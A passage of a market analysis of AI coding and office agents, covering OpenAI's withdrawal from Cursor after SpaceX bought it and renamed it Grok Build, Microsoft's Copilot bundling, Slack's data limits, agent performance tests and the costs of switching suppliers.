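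According to Newcomer, the losses came mainly from individual developers who used the tool heavily on subscriptions, and much of the money went to Anthropic for compute. Business customers, who paid partly by use, were much more profitable.

Suppose a developer pays Cursor $40 a month and uses Anthropic tokens with a list price of $50, which cost Anthropic $25 to produce. If Cursor pays the list price, it loses $10 on that developer, while Anthropic earns $25. If the developer moves to Claude Code at the same subscription price, Anthropic earns only $15 but has the customer to itself. Cursor can't make a profit on that developer at that price without a discount from Anthropic or a cheaper model of its own.

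Cursor built a model, Composer, by adapting Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot (daily.dev). Cursor's share of AI coding spending on Ramp still fell from about 41% in June 2025 to 26% in May 2026, and its reported $2 billion funding round did not close.

SpaceX offered Cursor a way out. It owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and had plenty of compute but no popular coding product. In April 2026 the two companies agreed to develop AI together, and SpaceX gained the option to invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion. In July they released Grok 4.5 (Engadget, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, 2026). SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares.

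Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice its contract allowed, and withheld future models in the meantime (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). It said it made the decision because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with it before, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated its terms of service.

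This concern is reasonable because Cursor produces a huge stream of model outputs on real programming tasks, which would make excellent training data for distillation into Grok. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing the outputs. It also notes that OpenAI had a commercial motive, since developers who want its best models in a harness built for those models now have more reason to use Codex.

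The decision could have been expensive for OpenAI. Press reports relayed by Simplify said the company expected more than $1 billion a year from Cursor, based on sales in the spring. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of user traffic (Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition*). On Sacra's figures, $1 billion would be about a fifth of Cursor's costs. The $1 billion and the 5% could both be right if developers used OpenAI's models for unusually long and expensive jobs, or if they used them less after the spring.

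Anthropic did the opposite. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, its co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add compute for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reports. But in 2025 Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. IDC attributes the difference to Anthropic's need for SpaceX's data centres. That is plausible, since Sacra puts one of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX at $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX could withdraw the capacity at short notice.

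On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The product kept Cursor's harness and still runs models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were still available after the 12 November deadline, with no new end date.

### How much power does a supplier have?

In Teece's terms, Cursor's harness was easy to imitate and the best models were scarce, so the labs had the advantage even before OpenAI refused to supply Cursor.

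Even so, Anysphere's shareholders received $60 billion, about 15 times annualised revenue, for a business that lost money on its customers. SpaceX was paying for wide use among programmers, which its own models had failed to win. Cursor brought it $608 million of revenue between the purchase and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). Over those 48 days, the annual pace was about $4.6 billion.

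It is unclear whether SpaceX can keep those customers. According to PitchBook (2026), Cursor's strongest defence is its ability to work with any lab's model, and the sale endangered that ability. If Grok improves enough, SpaceX will want customers to use it, and the other labs will have less reason to supply Grok Build. Otherwise, SpaceX will continue to depend on Anthropic.

Customers have little protection when a supplier withdraws. Developers can connect a personal OpenAI account to Cursor, but some of the most convenient features only work with models that Cursor supplies, according to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026). European rules on switching cloud services cover only customers who want to leave a provider, so they don't help when the provider withdraws (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

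### Microsoft and the rest of the office

In office work, Microsoft has the advantage over the labs because it owns the software people use to write documents and send email, as well as the system that controls who can open each file. Its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, works inside all of these and follows the same permissions.

In January 2026 Microsoft said that customers were paying for 15 million Copilot seats, out of more than 450 million commercial subscriptions to its office software. A share of about 3% after two years on sale suggests that most employers did not think Copilot was worth the extra $30 a month. Even so, 15 million seats at list price would bring in $5.4 billion a year, more than twice Claude Code's run rate a month later.

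Microsoft uses models from more than one lab in Copilot. It began with OpenAI's models, added Claude as an option in September 2025, and in March 2026 added an agent for longer tasks that it developed with Anthropic. Microsoft pays the labs as suppliers, keeps the customers, and can change the mix of models. Apple has the same arrangement with Google for Siri.

Since May 2026, Microsoft has also sold a $99 package that combines its office software, Copilot and tools for managing agents. Google had already gone further in January 2025, when it added Gemini to its Workspace plans and raised their prices slightly. An employer with either package will pay a lab only for the improvement in quality over what it already has.

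That difference doesn't need to be large. Suppose a lab charges $25 a month for each employee, or $300 a year, and an hour of work costs the employer $60. The lab's assistant pays for itself if it saves each person five hours a year more than Copilot does, which is about six minutes a week. But this saving is hard to prove, because hardly any employer can measure six minutes a week. The advantage is easier to see in programming, where a better agent finishes jobs that a worse one doesn't.

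Ramp's data probably understate how well bundling works. In April 2026 only 4.5% of its customers paid Google for AI, but many others get Gemini with Workspace and aren't billed for it separately (Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026)). Ramp concludes that the AI suppliers with a real hold over customers are companies like Google and Microsoft, whose other products are hard to leave.

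### Limits on data

An outside agent also needs access to what employees have written, which software firms can grant, slow down or charge for. Salesforce owns Slack, which many companies use for daily conversations, and sells its own agents, called Agentforce. In May 2025 Slack changed its terms to stop outside companies copying messages in bulk or training models on them. It also limited commercial apps not approved for its marketplace to one request a minute for a channel's history, with at most 15 messages per request.

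At that speed an app can read 21,600 messages a day, so it would need 15 months to read an archive of ten million. A company of a thousand people can build up that many messages in a couple of years, and would write several million more while the app was reading.

Slack has approved apps from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their agents can search messages when a user asks. But a lab with its own copy of the messages could combine them with emails and sales records, and would keep them if Slack's owner, Salesforce, withdrew access. Under the present terms, the lab has to request messages through Slack each time, and Salesforce can see how useful the answers are and set a price for access.

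Customers have reason to like these limits, because they don't want their confidential conversations spread over several companies' servers. This makes it hard to criticize the limits as mere obstruction, even where they also protect the incumbent's own agents.

### Connectors, clouds and consultants

The labs' first response has been connectors, which link an agent to other software. In 2024 Anthropic published a standard for them, the Model Context Protocol, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted. A software firm can build one connector that works with every lab's agents. This gives the labs access to far more systems than they could have reached by negotiating separately, but a connector that works with Claude also works with GPT, so neither lab gains an advantage over the other.

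The labs also sell through cloud companies, which already have contracts, security approvals and budgets at most large employers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through them in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, which long sold through Microsoft's cloud alone, added Amazon's in the spring. The cloud companies take a fee, and Microsoft and Google also sell rival agents to the same buyers.

In May 2026 both labs set up companies that send engineers to customers to install agents and connect them to existing systems. Anthropic's partners were the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and together they committed about $1.5 billion. The OpenAI Deployment Company started with more than $4 billion from a group led by the private-equity firm TPG. Private-equity firms own hundreds of businesses, from insurers to dental chains, and can encourage all of them to buy,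 so they give the labs a sales channel as well as money.

OpenAI may have paid a lot for that channel. Reuters reported in March that OpenAI was offering private-equity firms a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5%. If that is an annual rate and covers the whole $4 billion, the guarantee comes to $700 million a year, whether or not the businesses buy much AI. Those terms make the investors more like lenders than partners and leave OpenAI with most of the risk.

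Anthropic also sells Claude Cowork, an agent for general office tasks, and in November it launched office applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Microsoft, like Cursor, therefore sells a product that runs partly on a competitor's model. But Anthropic could not do Microsoft much harm by withdrawing its models, because Microsoft has hundreds of millions of subscriptions, models from several labs and its own cloud. Cursor had also started work on a general office agent before SpaceX bought it (Kay, in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork*).

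### How much work can agents finish?

The labs' revenue from agents would grow most if employers could hand whole jobs to them. Epoch AI tested this in November 2026 by giving six models tasks from its own work and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

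The models did best on a well-defined job, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Epoch AI is a small research group that does demanding work, so an insurer might get better results on routine claims.

An agent that scores 82% may save much less than 82% of the labour, depending on how hard its mistakes are to find. Say an analyst needs ten hours to write a report. If the agent's mistakes are easy to spot, checking and correcting its draft might take three hours, saving the employer seven. If the analyst has to rework every number to find them, it might take nine, saving only one. Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work, so employers cannot rely on the agent to check itself. Tests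 do part of the checking in software, but even there Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes verification as the growing bottleneck.

Spending data also suggest that people still supervise most agents. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) and Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian reason that unsupervised agents would keep working at weekends. But businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, like their other card spending, and the weekend share is not rising. The test is imperfect, because an unsupervised agent that answers customers' emails would also have less to do on a Sunday. Still, the data are evidence against the idea that companies run large numbers of agents around the clock on long projects.

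This partly benefits the labs. If an agent needs a supervisor, an employer buys it in addition to staff. The 17-point gap between two models with equal benchmark scores also means quality on real work can still justify a higher price.

### One supplier or several?

Companies increasingly pay more than one lab. In April 2026, 34.4% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Of those that paid either, 52% paid both, which works out to about 23% of all businesses on Ramp. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, put that share at 16% earlier in the year and 8% a year before that.

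Kharazian offers two explanations for the overlap. Engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case the overlap will last. Or companies may be trying a second supplier before they choose. So far the overlap has kept growing, which favours the first explanation, though it could still shrink when budgets tighten.

The Decoder cautions that Ramp's index shows which companies pay a lab, not how much they spend, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American. A company with 500 Claude subscriptions and three ChatGPT subscriptions counts as a customer of both. Companies on Microsoft's cloud mostly concentrate their work on one model, so many of the Ramp customers that pay both labs probably have a clear favourite too.

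Fewer businesses use open-weight models than the models' low prices would suggest. Kharazian's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* finds that only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI use them. Ramp measures this by payments to services that offer many models, including closed ones, so it would miss a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

The labs will compete harder for each other's customers if spending slows. Business spending on AI rose by 1.65% in October, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a pace that would add up to 22% over a year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that companies' spending on AI more than quadrupled this year, to $177 billion. The two figures can both be right if most of the growth came in the spring.

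### Are agents harder to leave than models?

Watkins, Kyars and PitchBook all expect agents to make it hard for customers to switch suppliers, unlike plain access to a model. That depends on whether the instructions, connections and tests a company builds around an agent work with only one supplier.

Coding is the best test of whether the labs can hold this market, because companies have used agents longest there, and the evidence mostly suggests they can't. Cursor lost 15 points of market share in eleven months. Of Anthropic's business customers on Ramp, 43% came from another AI supplier. Programmers usually keep an agent's instructions as text files next to the code, where any other agent can read them. Competitors that want Anthropic's customers also have an incentive to make switching easier. Grok Build can import a user's Claude Code settings and continue old sessions from Claude Code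 and Codex, 凤凰网 reports.

Large companies are slower to switch agents, but GitHub Copilot's strength among them seems to come more from purchasing rules and existing contracts than from anything the agent has learned. Anthropic and OpenAI can benefit from the same inertia once they have passed a company's security review and signed a contract.

Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on one lab's agents and has set up 200 regular jobs for them. If an employee needs two days to adapt and test each job for another lab's agents, at $800 a day, switching costs $320,000, or 16% of a year's bill. An equally good rival would have to charge at least 16% less for the switch to pay off within a year. This gives the lab useful protection, much more than if switching only meant changing two lines of code, but 16% is small compared with price cuts of 50% or 80% on a given level of ability.

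Leaving Microsoft would mean moving every document, mailbox and permission, and retraining the whole staff. So the employer in the example is tied far more closely to its office software than to its agents, and Microsoft can change the lab that supplies Copilot's models without the employer having to move anything.

Switching may also get easier as agents improve. SpaceX says a small team used Grok Build's own agents to rewrite its main interface in weeks instead of the months it had expected. A lab that wants a competitor's customer could presumably have its agents adapt and test those 200 jobs for free.
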